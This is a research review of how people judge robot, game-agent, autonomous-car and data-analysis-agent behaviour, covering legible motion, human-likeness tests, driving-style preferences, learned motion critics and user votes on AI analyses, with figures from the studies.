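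*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested people on a task in which a person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses their goal and helps. In a simulation with two objects close together, 20 people answered, at a pause halfway through, whether the robot had understood their goal. They said yes in 38 per cent of trials when the robot had helped along the most direct path, 96 per cent when its help was moderately legible, and 99 per cent when its help was strongly legible.

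Ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 3.90 out of 10 for direct help to 6.70 for moderate legibility and 8.35 for strong legibility, but ratings of how well people had worked with it rose from 4.25 to 7.00, then levelled off at 6.95. Some people found the clearest motion overly assertive. With a real robot arm, 15 people rated the collaboration at 8.17 with legible help and 5.28 with direct help. They used the joystick 27 per cent less with legible help, although each reach took 12 per cent longer. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Clear motion might then reveal the mistake sooner, and *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) proposes that people correct legible robots earlier for this reason.

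### Passing a robot in a hallway

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor can see where it is going, but needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. The robot used five methods in turn. One signalled the robot's destination, one signalled a passing side chosen at random, and one signalled nothing. The other two adapted the side to the walker. "Dynamic" signalling chose the side the walker seemed less likely to take, and "social momentum" reinforced whichever side was already emerging.

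| What the robot signalled | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Time between a safe passing course and the closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s |
| Passing side, dynamic | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s |
| Passing side, random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, because the most efficient path down a corridor already shows where the robot is going. Signalling a random side gave walkers nearly a second more to adjust than no signal did, but only the methods that adapted to the walker raised competence ratings. People therefore seem to have rated the robot on consideration as well as clarity, though the experiment cannot fully separate the two, since a robot that adapts also gets out of the way.

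Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the cost in the model by a number λ. In the reaching example, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability that a viewer assigns to the right-hand object halfway through the reach, from 0.68 to 0.59 on the straight path and from 0.88 to 0.73 on the bent one. A distracted viewer of the bent path would still be more certain of the goal than an attentive viewer of the straight path.

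To test the effect of distraction, the researchers had another 45 people listen to a recorded passage and answer questions about it on a phone as they walked. They compared the two adaptive methods with a robot that gave no signal. Walkers changed speed less abruptly beside the social-momentum robot than beside the one that gave no signal, and they spent 2.35 seconds on a safe course before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds. Yet their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly, so a reward model fitted to those ratings would have missed a benefit that showed in how people walked.

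### One cost function for every viewer?

In 2014, Dragan and Srinivasa named finding the cost function C as a main unsolved problem, and it remains one. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues call the assumption that viewer and robot share a cost function "convenient but restrictive".

A shared function is still a useful first guess. Most people expected the dot to move in a straight line, and before any training, people picked HERB's more natural reach almost twice as often as chance. The guess gets worse as the body gets more complicated, which may be because viewers disagree about the robot's body rather than about what makes a motion good. Most of the five people interviewed about HERB gave reasons to do with its body, such as the size of its hand or the stiffness of its arm. They could all have expected an efficient reach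 and still imagined different ones, just as two people can disagree about a swerving robot because only one suspects a wet floor. If so, showing people what HERB's hand and joints can do might make their expectations agree sooner than showing them more reaches. None of these experiments tried that, and five interviews are too few to settle whether the explanation is right.

Some differences do seem to be matters of taste. *ELEGNT* (2025) compared purely functional robot movements with expressive ones, a broader category than legible motion. Expressive movement clearly raised ratings in social tasks such as conversation, but made no significant difference to several ratings in practical tasks such as lighting a photograph. Older people favoured it less than younger people did, but every group rated it above functional movement.

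Pagliarani and colleagues propose dropping the assumed cost function. They would instead collect motions that people would choose or endorse for a given task, then refine the estimate of what people expect by recording when they step in to stop or correct the robot. A model of this kind can represent several distinct expected motions. That matters for a robot like HERB because a single cost function fitted to everyone's drawings might favour a path halfway between the straight and the bent ones, even though few people drew such a path. The data would have to come from people doing the task, since those who made tea with HERB and those who only watched it disagreed about which reach they had expected.

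## A game character walking to a goal: equal success, different verdicts

If several agents reach the same goal equally fast, a viewer who favours one of them must be judging something other than success. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) came close to creating this situation with characters in a commercial video game. Each character started on an island, jumped across to the main map and ran to a goal in one of 16 places. The researchers left out the game's usual fighting and collecting.

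Three agents learned the task by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The "symbolic" agent received a simple description of its surroundings, and the "hybrid" agent also received a small image. Both came from earlier work by Sam Devlin and colleagues. The third, the "reward-shaping" agent, was a hybrid agent with different rewards and a wider choice of turns. All three needed about 140 steps to reach the goal at the start of training and about 60 steps, or 12 seconds, by the end.

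### Telling the agents from people

Online judges took the Human Navigation Turing Test, which Devlin and colleagues introduced in 2021. They tried to tell an agent from a person just by watching. Each judge saw six pairs of videos, with a person controlling the character in one video and an agent controlling the character in the other. For each pair, the judge chose the video that "navigates more like a human would in the real world", explained the choice and rated their certainty from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain).

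| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct choices | Range of the middle half of judges | Median uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67–1.00 | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67–1.00 | 1.92 |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 0.50 | 0.33–0.67 | 2.17 |

A typical judge identified the person in five of the six pairs when the other character was a symbolic or hybrid agent, but in only three of six, the rate expected by chance, when it was the reward-shaping agent. Yet judges were as confident about the reward-shaping agent as about the symbolic one, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Experience with video games did not significantly predict accuracy either. Milani and colleagues suggest this is because everyone watches people walk and run.

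All the judges in a group saw the same six pairs, so the result for each agent depends on six recordings. The statistical test accounted for variation between judges but not between recordings. The human clips differed between groups because the researchers matched them to each agent's goals. The agents' clips also differed in length, averaging 8.3 seconds for the symbolic agent and 15.3 for the hybrid. But judges detected these two agents about equally well, so length is unlikely to have given them away.

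### Putting complaints into a reward

The symbolic and hybrid agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and smaller amounts for getting closer to it. They lost 1 point if they died, for example by falling off the map, and 0.01 for every step they took. None of these rewards concerned style. When the researchers watched the two agents, they noticed that the characters swung the camera or turned suddenly, often ran into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly. They made four changes for the reward-shaping agent:

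- a penalty for changing the camera angle by more than a set amount in one step
- a penalty of 0.05 for hitting a wall
- a penalty of 0.01 for any step that covered less than 220 map units
- six turning angles on each side, from 18 to 90 degrees, instead of three (30, 45 and 90)

The three penalties are a guess at some of what the judges object to and how strongly. Hitting a wall carries the same penalty as taking five extra steps, so the agent should accept a detour of up to about a second to avoid a collision. Nobody asked the judges whether they would make the same trade-off. The researchers based the sizes of the penalties on earlier training rewards and on experts' views of what mattered.

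The finer turns, by contrast, change the agent's available actions rather than its reward. An agent that needed to turn 18 degrees but could turn no less than 30 would overshoot and have to correct itself. A judge might see this as wobbling, even if the agent was following the best course available.

Together, the four changes were enough to bring judges down to chance. The experiment cannot show which of them mattered, because it compared only an agent with none of the changes and an agent with all four. The finer turns might account for most of the effect and the speed penalty for none of it. The changes also overlap. A character that hits a wall slows down and often has to turn sharply, so penalising collisions alone could reduce all three faults. Training four more agents, each without a different one of the changes, would show how much worse the result gets when each is missing.

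### The reasons judges gave

The researchers sampled three written explanations from each judge who had seen the hybrid or the reward-shaping agent. They removed those that were ambiguous or fitted none of their categories, which left 395. Two people sorted these into six kinds of reason, and an explanation could contain more than one. Both people sorted the same quarter of the explanations, and their agreement on that quarter averaged 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

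| Reason | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Steady or jerky movement of the character or camera | "Movements are way more smooth" |
| Goal-directedness | Whether the character seems to know where it is going | "Deliberate camera movements" |
| Collision avoidance | Whether it keeps clear of obstacles | "Runs into a box" |
| Response to surroundings | Whether it keeps to paths, explores or collects useful items | "Ignores all the health/mana/etc" |
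| Intuition | An impression the judge cannot explain | "Just a feeling" |
| Comparison with oneself | Whether the judge would play that way | "how I navigate with that view" |

Smoothness was the most common reason, making up about 40 per cent of the reasons judges gave about the clip they thought was human and 49 per cent of those about the other clip. Goal-directedness and response to surroundings were also common. Judges generally described the clip they thought was human as smoother, more purposeful and more responsive.

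People often cited smoothness, which suggests that the camera penalty and the finer turns mattered more than the other changes, but people's reasons don't reliably show what influenced their judgements. The reasons also can't show whether the penalty for moving slowly mattered, because none of the six categories covers speed.

Judges gave a similar mix of reasons for both agents, although they could reliably detect only the hybrid. They seem to have started the test with a fairly fixed idea of how humans move. Looking for the jerkier character helped them detect the hybrid, and they did the same with the other agent even though its designers had removed much of the jerkiness.

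### Smooth like a person or smooth like a machine

Milani and colleagues also compared judges who were right in at least five of the six pairs with the rest. Both groups mentioned smoothness equally often, but the more accurate judges more often took smooth movement as a sign of a person. The others more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected AI to move more perfectly than people do.

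In a cost function for human-likeness, roughness would have a positive weight for the first kind of judge and a negative weight for the second. Pooling equal numbers of both would give roughness a weight near zero, which would hide the disagreement.

The accurate judges may not have been more perceptive. Their belief that people move smoothly helped them because the hybrid agent was jerky. If the agent had been smoother than any person, the other belief would have helped instead. The two groups had also mostly watched different agents. At least half of the hybrid agent's judges were right in five or more pairs, compared with at most about a quarter of the reward-shaping agent's. Judges gave a similar mix of reasons for both agents, which is some evidence that watching different agents didn't cause the whole difference between the groups, but comparing judges who had all seen the same agent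 would be more convincing.

Less accurate judges also referred more often to the surroundings. One of them wrongly picked an agent because it took "the more obvious route", explaining that a person "would take the easiest route". This was a sensible use of the principle of rational action, but the person in the other video had gone the long way round.

If beliefs about AI affect the verdict in this way, verdicts on the same clips could change with those beliefs. Someone who has mostly seen clumsy game characters has reason to treat a wobble as a sign of a machine, while someone used to highly capable AI may treat it as a sign of a person.

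### Looking human and being good

The main limitation is that judges chose the clip in which the character moved more like a human, but did not say which one they approved of. A judge who expects machines to move more perfectly than people might call the smoother character a machine and still prefer to have it on their team. Milani and colleagues cite earlier research in which players had more fun against human-like opponents, but players may not want the same behaviour from a guide or teammate.

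Judges did not agree on what the question meant. The researchers checked 53 explanations to see whether the judge had in mind a person moving through the real world or a person playing a game. Eleven were clearly about playing a game, two were clearly about the real world, and the other 40 could have been either. The difference can reverse a verdict. One judge objected to a jump because a real person would be badly hurt jumping from that height, but players make such jumps all the time.

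Another judge thought a character looked human because it "bumps into a wall briefly before readjusting", as a distracted player might. The wall penalty would have trained the agent to avoid such bumps. The researchers suspect that their opening questions about gaming experience made the judges think of players. The instructions probably had the same effect, because they told judges to assume that the human was a competent player who knew the map.

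### "That is how I would do it"

Some judges compared a character's movement with how they would play. Nobody recorded these judges playing, so we can't check whether the characters they picked moved as the judges would have. Driving simulators allow this check because they record how each person drives.

Basu and colleagues found that students preferred a more cautious driving style than their own but tended to mistake it for theirs. The researchers conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. Alternatively, people may first decide which car they like and then assume they drive that way. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the students rated comfort, safety, preference and similarity to their own driving in the same interview.

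The students may have failed to recognise themselves partly because the researchers had disguised the replays. They changed the scenery and the other cars, and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble that had helped people in a pilot study recognise their own driving.

The wish for caution also depended on the driving task. It was statistically significant in only two of the four, one of which involved changing lanes while another car approached fast from behind. In a simpler lane change, several students had left more room than even the defensive car did, and the style students preferred was on average less cautious than their own. Students seem to have wanted a particular amount of room rather than as much as possible. The evidence is limited because they could choose only among four styles, and the main test treated 15 people's answers on four tasks as about 60 independent observations.

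### Being driven by oneself

A larger experiment, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), gave a clearer result. It studied how cars steer on country roads, using a simulator that physically moves. Thirty-two people rode with four driving styles. The passive style cut corners less than the sporty one and moved further away from oncoming traffic, the "rail" style always kept to the middle of the lane, and the fourth exactly replayed the person's own driving. Higher ratings are better.

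| Style | Satisfaction | Comfort | Naturalness | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.34 | 8.40 | 8.44 | 8.44 |
| Rail | 7.94 | 7.92 | 8.01 | 7.87 |
| Own driving | 6.96 | 7.06 | 7.98 | 7.63 |
| Sporty | 5.73 | 5.80 | 6.84 | 6.64 |

People were significantly less satisfied and less comfortable with their own driving than with the passive style, and found it less predictable. A passenger can't anticipate the next turn of the wheel as a driver can, even when the car is replaying the passenger's own driving. The replays may also have included mistakes, since half the participants had never driven in a simulator before. A low rating for a replay could therefore reflect how someone handled an unfamiliar simulator rather than how they normally drive.

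Only 18 per cent of the participants clearly recognised their replay, while 59 per cent noticed some similarity and 23 per cent noticed none. Just 15 per cent saw clear differences in how the styles reacted to oncoming traffic, yet participants rated themselves less relaxed in oncoming traffic with every style except the passive one, which moved aside the most. With the replay, the average rating fell from 0.95 to 0.66, but with the passive style it hardly changed, from 1.34 to 1.31. The passive style was gentler in other ways too, so moving aside may not be the whole explanation. But if it contributed, a criterion that few people clearly noticed affected how relaxed they felt.

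Haselberger and colleagues point out that earlier studies conflict, and that some found people do prefer their own driving style. Age may explain part of the conflict. In 2018 Hartwich and colleagues found that drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar style, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred a faster style than their own. Older drivers may slow down because their reactions have become slower, which would give them no reason to want an automated car to drive slowly too.

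### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In more recent experiments, people set the car's style themselves instead of choosing from a short list, and the results broadly agree with those of Basu and colleagues. *From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. The 28 participants generally wanted a larger gap than they left when driving themselves, although the difference varied with driving style and personality. Participants felt less safe when the available settings did not match the gap they wanted.

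In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had 14 people drive on a simulated motorway and then adjust an automated car to their liking. The adjusted car drove more slowly and smoothly than the participants had, stayed closer to the middle of the lane and kept further from the vehicle ahead. Participants did not choose all of these differences, since they could adjust only when the car started overtaking, how sharply it cornered and when it moved back into the lane. The smoothness and lane-keeping may have come largely from the software.

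Shah and colleagues also report that people's preferences were often the inverse of their own driving, because a measure of similarity between the two was mostly negative. If the researchers measured everything from a shared average, a general wish for caution would be enough to make the similarity negative, even if faster drivers chose faster cars. Suppose one person drives at 130 kilometres an hour and chooses 115 for the car, while another drives at 120 and chooses 105. The average of all four speeds is 117.5. Both people drive faster than this average and choose a speed below it, so their driving and their choices appear to be opposites, although the faster driver chose the faster car.

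All of these experiments took place in simulators, where nobody could be hurt and delays had no real consequences. The results consistently show that people tend to want an automated car to drive more cautiously than they do, but differ on how much more. They don't show whether people would still want that extra caution after a year of being driven.

A person's driving is useful evidence of what they want from a car, but a poor model to copy exactly. Inverse optimal control, applied to recordings of someone's driving, would infer what that person tries to minimise at the wheel, but they may weigh the same things differently as a passenger. Better imitation would not solve this. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which a personalised system's driving was recognisable as each driver's own style, but people can recognise their style without wanting the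 car to drive that way.

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that summarises a person's driving style in three numbers, then adjusts them to make the car more or less aggressive while largely preserving other habits, such as how much time it spends in the left lane. In experiments with 54 people, how much someone liked a style similar to their own depended on their personality, how fast they drove and how similar they believed the style to be. The system can learn a person's style by watching them drive, but it needs other evidence, such as the passenger's reactions, to determine how far to depart from it.

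## Simulated bodies and humanoid robots: high scores that look wrong

A simulated human body can move in many more ways than a game character, so a score for the task alone leaves much more of its behaviour open. The humanoid that Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) describe in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* has 69 control signals, which its controller sets 30 times a second. In a ten-second trial the controller therefore chooses 20,700 numbers. One of the tasks is to run, and its reward at each step is

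r = 1 if v_x² + v_y² > 2, and 0 otherwise,

where v_x and v_y are the horizontal speeds of the pelvis in metres per second. Any movement faster than √2, or about 1.4 metres per second, earns full marks. The rule does not mention posture, arms or direction, and even a brisk walk would satisfy it. A controller that hops sideways with its arms flailing can score as well as a sprinter, so reinforcement learning has no reason to settle on the movement a person would use.

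Sometimes odd movement even scores higher. When the task was to reach a particular pose, controllers trained on the score alone tended to get there faster but less naturally. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanoid Factors* that a human-like shape leads people to expect human-like behaviour. People may therefore be especially quick to notice unnatural movement in a humanoid.

### Human motion as a second score

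Milani and colleagues wrote penalties by hand for the faults they saw in their game characters. Tirinzoni and colleagues instead used 29 hours of motion-capture recordings, 8,902 in all, of people walking, dancing and doing other everyday things. While their controller, Meta Motivo, practised, a second neural network called a discriminator learned to tell recorded body states from simulated ones. If the discriminator gives a state a probability D of coming from a recording, the controller earns

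log(D / (1 − D)).

The reward is 0 for a state that is equally likely to be recorded or simulated (D = 0.5), 1.39 when D = 0.8, and −1.39 when D = 0.2. Training adds this reward, multiplied by a constant, to the value of the task. The resulting cost function for human-likeness is based on how people move, not on what viewers think of movement.

Motivo can attempt a new task without further practice. For comparison, the researchers used TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train three controllers for each task on the score alone, and kept the best. For each of 45 tasks with a reward rule and 50 poses to reach, 50 raters watched unlabelled videos of both controllers. They judged whether each had achieved the objective and, separately, which looked more human-like, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers.

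On the reward tasks, TD3 earned an average of 250 points per trial and Motivo earned 152. Yet raters thought the two succeeded about equally often, and they found Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4 per cent.

On the poses, the computed success rate was 98 per cent for TD3 and 48 per cent for Motivo. Raters found Motivo more human-like in 69 per cent of cases, TD3 in 6 per cent, and the two equally good in 20 per cent. The success rates based on raters' judgements were apparently 6 per cent higher than the computed rate for Motivo and 11 per cent lower for TD3. The paper is inconsistent about which controller raters thought more successful; it is TD3 in the main text and Motivo in the appendix. On some tasks, raters called Motivo's behaviour human-like even though they thought it had failed, so their ratings of human-likeness did not simply repeat their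 ratings of success.

The gap was widest when the humanoid had to walk forwards while holding its arms at set heights. TD3 again scored higher (181 against 133), but about 98 per cent of raters found Motivo more natural. The recordings also influenced how Motivo moved when the rules were vague. Under the running rule, it ran forwards, probably because most of the recorded runners did. Two other rules required it to stand with its right foot above 0.5 metres or above 1.2 metres. The higher position would have satisfied both rules, but Motivo used a different posture for each, apparently the simplest that met the rule.

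These results do not isolate the effect of the recordings, because Motivo and TD3 also differ in how they learn. When the researchers removed the human-motion reward from Motivo's algorithm, the humanoid could barely stand up, so that version was not a useful comparison. Still, the difference of 83 to 4 is far larger than the differences viewers reported between speed patterns on robot arms. The researchers did not ask the raters which behaviour they would rather have.

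### Opening a door with the back of the hand

Motivo is penalised for moving unlike a person. A stricter approach is to give an agent few ways to do so, by letting it choose only from human-like movements. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated hand that has to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball. A person operating the hand remotely had recorded 25 demonstrations of each task. The researchers cut these into chunks of several consecutive actions, nine in the best version, and trained a network to compress the chunks into a small numbered set. The agent learns from rewards which number to pick next, and the network turns that number into a chunk that suits the hand's current position.

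The team applied the method to three learning algorithms. SAC learns only by trial and error, while IQL and RLPD also use demonstrations. Nineteen evaluators watched a human clip beside an agent's clip and chose the one they thought was human. If an agent moved exactly like a person, they would choose its clip half the time.

| Algorithm | Task success, unrestricted | Task success, human-like chunks | Passed as human, unrestricted | Passed as human, human-like chunks |
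|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 14% | 39% | 13% | 32% |
| SAC | 19% | 28% | 19% | 34% |
| RLPD | 68% | 52% | 24% | 39% |

The door task shows most clearly that an agent can succeed without looking human. The unrestricted SAC agent opened the door in 43 per cent of trials but almost never passed as human. The unrestricted RLPD agent succeeded in 96 per cent of trials, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled without gripping. One evaluator complained that it "opened the door rudely". With human-like chunks, RLPD gripped the handle, turned it and pulled, and still succeeded in 93 per cent of trials.

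On hammering, however, the chunks cut RLPD's success from 100 to 56 per cent, so how much success an agent loses by moving like a person can depend on the task. An agent trained just to copy the demonstrations, with no reward, succeeded in only 11 per cent of trials and passed as human no more often than the unrestricted RLPD agent. Each agent received only 19 judgements per task, so the figures for single tasks are rough.

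A successor, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026), sorts the chunks into fine-grained types and then groups these into broader ones. With RLPD, this raised average success from 52 to 61 per cent, still below the unrestricted agent's 68. In a new test with 22 evaluators, the agent passed as human 43 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the earlier version. If the evaluators' 528 comparisons were spread evenly over the ten agents, each agent had about 53, so the difference is roughly three judgements. For each agent and task, the researchers ranked 25 trials by success and human-likeness and showed one of the top five. This treated all the agents equally, but their ordinary behaviour would probably pass less often.

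The evaluators' comments suggest that success does affect judgements of human-likeness. They often identified SAC agents by their failures. Motivo's raters were more forgiving of failure, perhaps because they could answer "neither", whereas these evaluators knew that one of the two clips was human and could assume that a person would manage the task. The evaluators also noticed how agents handled objects. The precision and force of IQL agents seemed mechanical, while RLPD's gradual, sweeping approach looked natural.

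One evaluator mistook a real person's clip for a machine's because the hand twice overshot its target and corrected itself. Luqman and colleagues attribute the overshooting to the remote control. A demonstration can therefore contain faults that viewers don't consider human, and an agent that learns from it may copy them.

### Learning the criteria from viewers' choices

Both approaches take recorded human motion as the standard, whereas MotionCritic, introduced in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), uses viewers' judgements. Its designers assume that people have an implicit model H that rates the quality of a movement. Since nobody can inspect H, they collected people's judgements of pairs of movements in a dataset called MotionPercept. They then trained a neural network, the critic C, to rank each pair the same way, so that C(x) > C(y) whenever H(x) > H(y).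 C is an implicit cost function with the sign reversed, and it can learn its own features instead of using a list written by researchers.

In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a similar model for humanoid robots that copy recorded human movements. Engineers usually score this by the average error in the joint angles, but a robot can match the angles closely while its feet slide across the floor. The team recorded 153 hours of movement by 24 professional performers, including dance teachers and fitness coaches, and had four existing controllers reproduce the movements on a simulated robot. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics then compared about 12,000 pairs of five-second clips.

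The resulting model, HumanScore, receives 539 numbers for each of the 250 frames in a clip. These describe the movement the robot should copy, its actual motion, its motor commands and the forces on its feet. The researchers fitted the model to the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. For pairs that an annotator called similar, training moves the two scores closer together. The table gives the share of clear preferences that each measure predicted correctly, averaged over four kinds of movement. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

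| Measure | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| HumanScore | 91% |
| Error in position of body parts | 84% |
| Error in joint speeds | 84% |
| Error in joint angles | 80% |
| Match of foot contacts | 79% |
| Average jerk | 72% |
| Average acceleration | 69% |

Joint error gets about twice as many pairs wrong as HumanScore, and jerk about three times as many. Jerk may do badly because it doesn't depend on what the robot should be doing, and a robot that stood still would have none. Joint error can also rank controllers differently from HumanScore. On movements that imitate handling objects, the controller TWIST2 had a lower joint error than SONIC (0.111 against 0.128 radians), but its HumanScore was only 28 out of 100, compared with SONIC's 55. HumanScore can also differ from the success rate. On kneeling, rolling and other movements close to the ground, the controller Humanoid-GPT completed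 33 per cent of trials and SONIC 20 per cent, but SONIC had a slightly higher HumanScore.

The 91 per cent needs some caution, because the annotators were given their criteria. They were instructed to check first for falls and failures, and then to compare jitter, foot sliding, consistency of walking and naturalness, in that order. HumanScore may therefore have learned the instructions as much as anybody's implicit cost function, and people without training in robotics might weigh the same faults differently. The training and test pairs also came from the same four controllers. One of them, GMT, completed 17 per cent of everyday movements, while Humanoid-GPT completed 94 per cent, so a model could do well on such a pair just by recognising which controller made which clip. Testing HumanScore on a fifth controller would show how much this matters. Comparing HumanScore with a weighted sum of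 the simple measures would also be fairer than comparing it with each one alone.

Two other results suggest that the model does respond to the motion itself. Its agreement with annotators rose steadily as it was given more of a clip, from one second up to five, as one would expect if it was detecting drift or repeated sliding. Removing foot-contact information hurt performance most on movements close to the ground, where contact matters most. Liu, Qi and colleagues also cite a 2026 proposal for a "Motion Turing Test", which evaluates how human-like humanoid robots are. HumanScore instead judges how well a robot performs a particular movement.

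### Training a robot on a learned judge

Researchers can also use a model that scores motion to train a robot. The MotionCritic paper explains how to use its critic to improve a system that generates human movements, while *HumanTracker* leaves training on HumanScore to future work. To show that training had improved the motion, new viewers would have to compare movements from before and after it. A rising score would not show this, since the spoon-feeding robot also scored highly while putting the spoon in the wrong place.

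A robot has some room to exploit HumanScore. Annotators watched videos, but the model also receives motor commands and contact forces, which viewers can't see. If smooth commands tended to go with good-looking motion in the training clips, the model may have learned to reward the commands themselves, and a robot could then raise its score without looking any better. Standing still should not earn a good score, though, because HumanScore also takes into account which movement the robot should be copying.

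Motivo comes closest to testing this. It was trained against a discriminator, a learned judge of human motion, and people who had played no part in the training overwhelmingly found its motion more human-like in comparisons. But the discriminator kept learning as the controller changed, so any motion that fooled it soon became a new example of simulated motion for it to detect. A judge fitted once to people's choices lacks this protection, and updating it would mean asking people for new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changed. Even with this protection, Motivo sometimes moved unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing.

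### One judge and several tastes

HumanScore combines the choices of six people, who all followed the same instructions. Other viewers may differ about what matters. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, the viewers of robot handwriting rated how much each factor had influenced their judgements on a five-point scale. The standard deviation for every factor was about one point, so a factor that mattered a lot to one viewer could matter little to another. The users who adjusted how a robot loaded a dishwasher also wanted different amounts of smoothness.

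Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, start from the assumption that people's wishes differ, and trained a simulated humanoid whose walk a user can adjust. The total reward is

r = a·r_task + b(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₅r₅),

where a and b are constants and the five style rewards concern energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The weights w add up to 1. The controller practises with many combinations of weights, so a user can later change them without retraining it.

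The main difficulty is changing one style without disturbing the others. Some disturbance is unavoidable, because raising one weight means lowering the rest. When the researchers added up the rewards before training on them, as in the formula, raising a style's weight increased that style's reward by 0.45 per unit of weight and shifted each of the others by an average of 0.29. When they estimated the effect of each reward separately and combined the estimates later, the increase fell to 0.23 and the average shift to 0.11. In a second simulator, combining the rewards later also reduced the disturbance, but the requested style responded almost as strongly as it did with early combination. The experiments involved no human viewers, so they do not show whether people would notice the change they had asked for, or like it.

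A model that averages viewers' preferences can push a robot towards extreme behaviour that many of them dislike. Suppose 60 per cent of viewers always choose the walk with more arm swing and 40 per cent always choose the one with less. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices gives the walk with more swing an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, the same as if every viewer had a mild preference for it. A robot trained to maximise that score would swing its arms as much as it could on every walk, and 40 per cent of viewers would dislike all of them. An adjustable controller could suit both groups, but it would need information about which group each viewer belonged to.

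## Data-analysis agents: what people reward when they read a report

Anyone can see whether a simulated walker falls over, but someone who asks an AI agent to analyse a spreadsheet often cannot tell whether the report's conclusions are right without redoing the work. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 choices from 779 people in this position.

Each user submitted a request with their own data and picked an AI model, and the platform added a second one. Both models worked in the same software, where they could inspect the data, write and run code, and produce files. The user then saw the two complete analyses in random order, without the models' names, and voted for one. Twelve models took part over four months. On average, an analysis took 12 minutes and produced about 10 figures. PDF reports averaged 13 pages and about 3,200 words.

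### The weight of a figure

Analyses that ran longer won 69 per cent of the time, but this may only mean that the best models also work longest. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues gave every model its own strength and added nine measured features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = δ + (η_A − η_B) + α₁z₁ + … + α₉z₉.

δ accounts for any tendency to choose the analysis in position A, η is a model's strength, z is how far A exceeds B on a feature, and α is that feature's weight. Reversing the signs of the weights turns the formula into a cost function. If one model usually beats another, the fit in effect tests whether it wins even more often when it draws more figures than the other.

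Each z is the difference between the two analyses in log(1 + count), divided by the standard deviation of that difference across all pairs. Going from 4 figures to 9 therefore counts as much as going from 9 to 19. Each odds ratio in the table is the factor by which the odds of winning change when z rises by 1. A value above 1 means that having more of the feature goes with higher odds of winning.

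| Feature | Odds ratio, feature alone | Odds ratio, other eight held fixed | 95% interval for the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.36–2.14 |
| Running time | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.29–1.99 |
| Tables | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.34–1.91 |
| Files produced | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.01–1.57 |
| Tool calls | 1.48 | 1.08 | 0.74–1.55 |
| Model turns | 1.51 | 0.99 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Tokens (units of text processed) | 1.56 | 0.94 | 0.66–1.32 |
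| Words | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.52–1.26 |
| Pages | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.45–1.14 |

A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as running a script.

Suppose two equally strong models produce analyses that differ only in how many figures they contain. If one analysis has one standard deviation more figures, its odds of winning are 1.68 to 1, or a probability of about 63 per cent. With a lead of two standard deviations, the odds are 1.68², or 2.82 to 1, and the probability is 74 per cent. A lead of one standard deviation in either running time or tables gives a probability of about 61 per cent, and the same lead in files gives 55 per cent.

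The number of words and tool calls had no clear effect once the other features were held fixed. The intervals are wide, so users may still have mildly liked or disliked longer text. The effects of features that rise together are also hard to separate. A report with more pages but the same number of words, figures and tables is mostly more spread out, and few users would have an opinion about that.

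The weights describe associations. Even with the models held fixed, the quality of each analysis can vary. A model that explores one dataset more thoroughly will probably take longer and draw more figures, so users may be rewarding the exploration rather than the extra time or figures.

### The reasons users ticked

Users gave reasons in 1,751 of the comparisons and could tick several. The most common was "more complete" (60.9 per cent), followed by "more accurate" (48.5), "better charts" (31.8), "better report" (23.8), "better code" (18.2) and "faster" (11.1).

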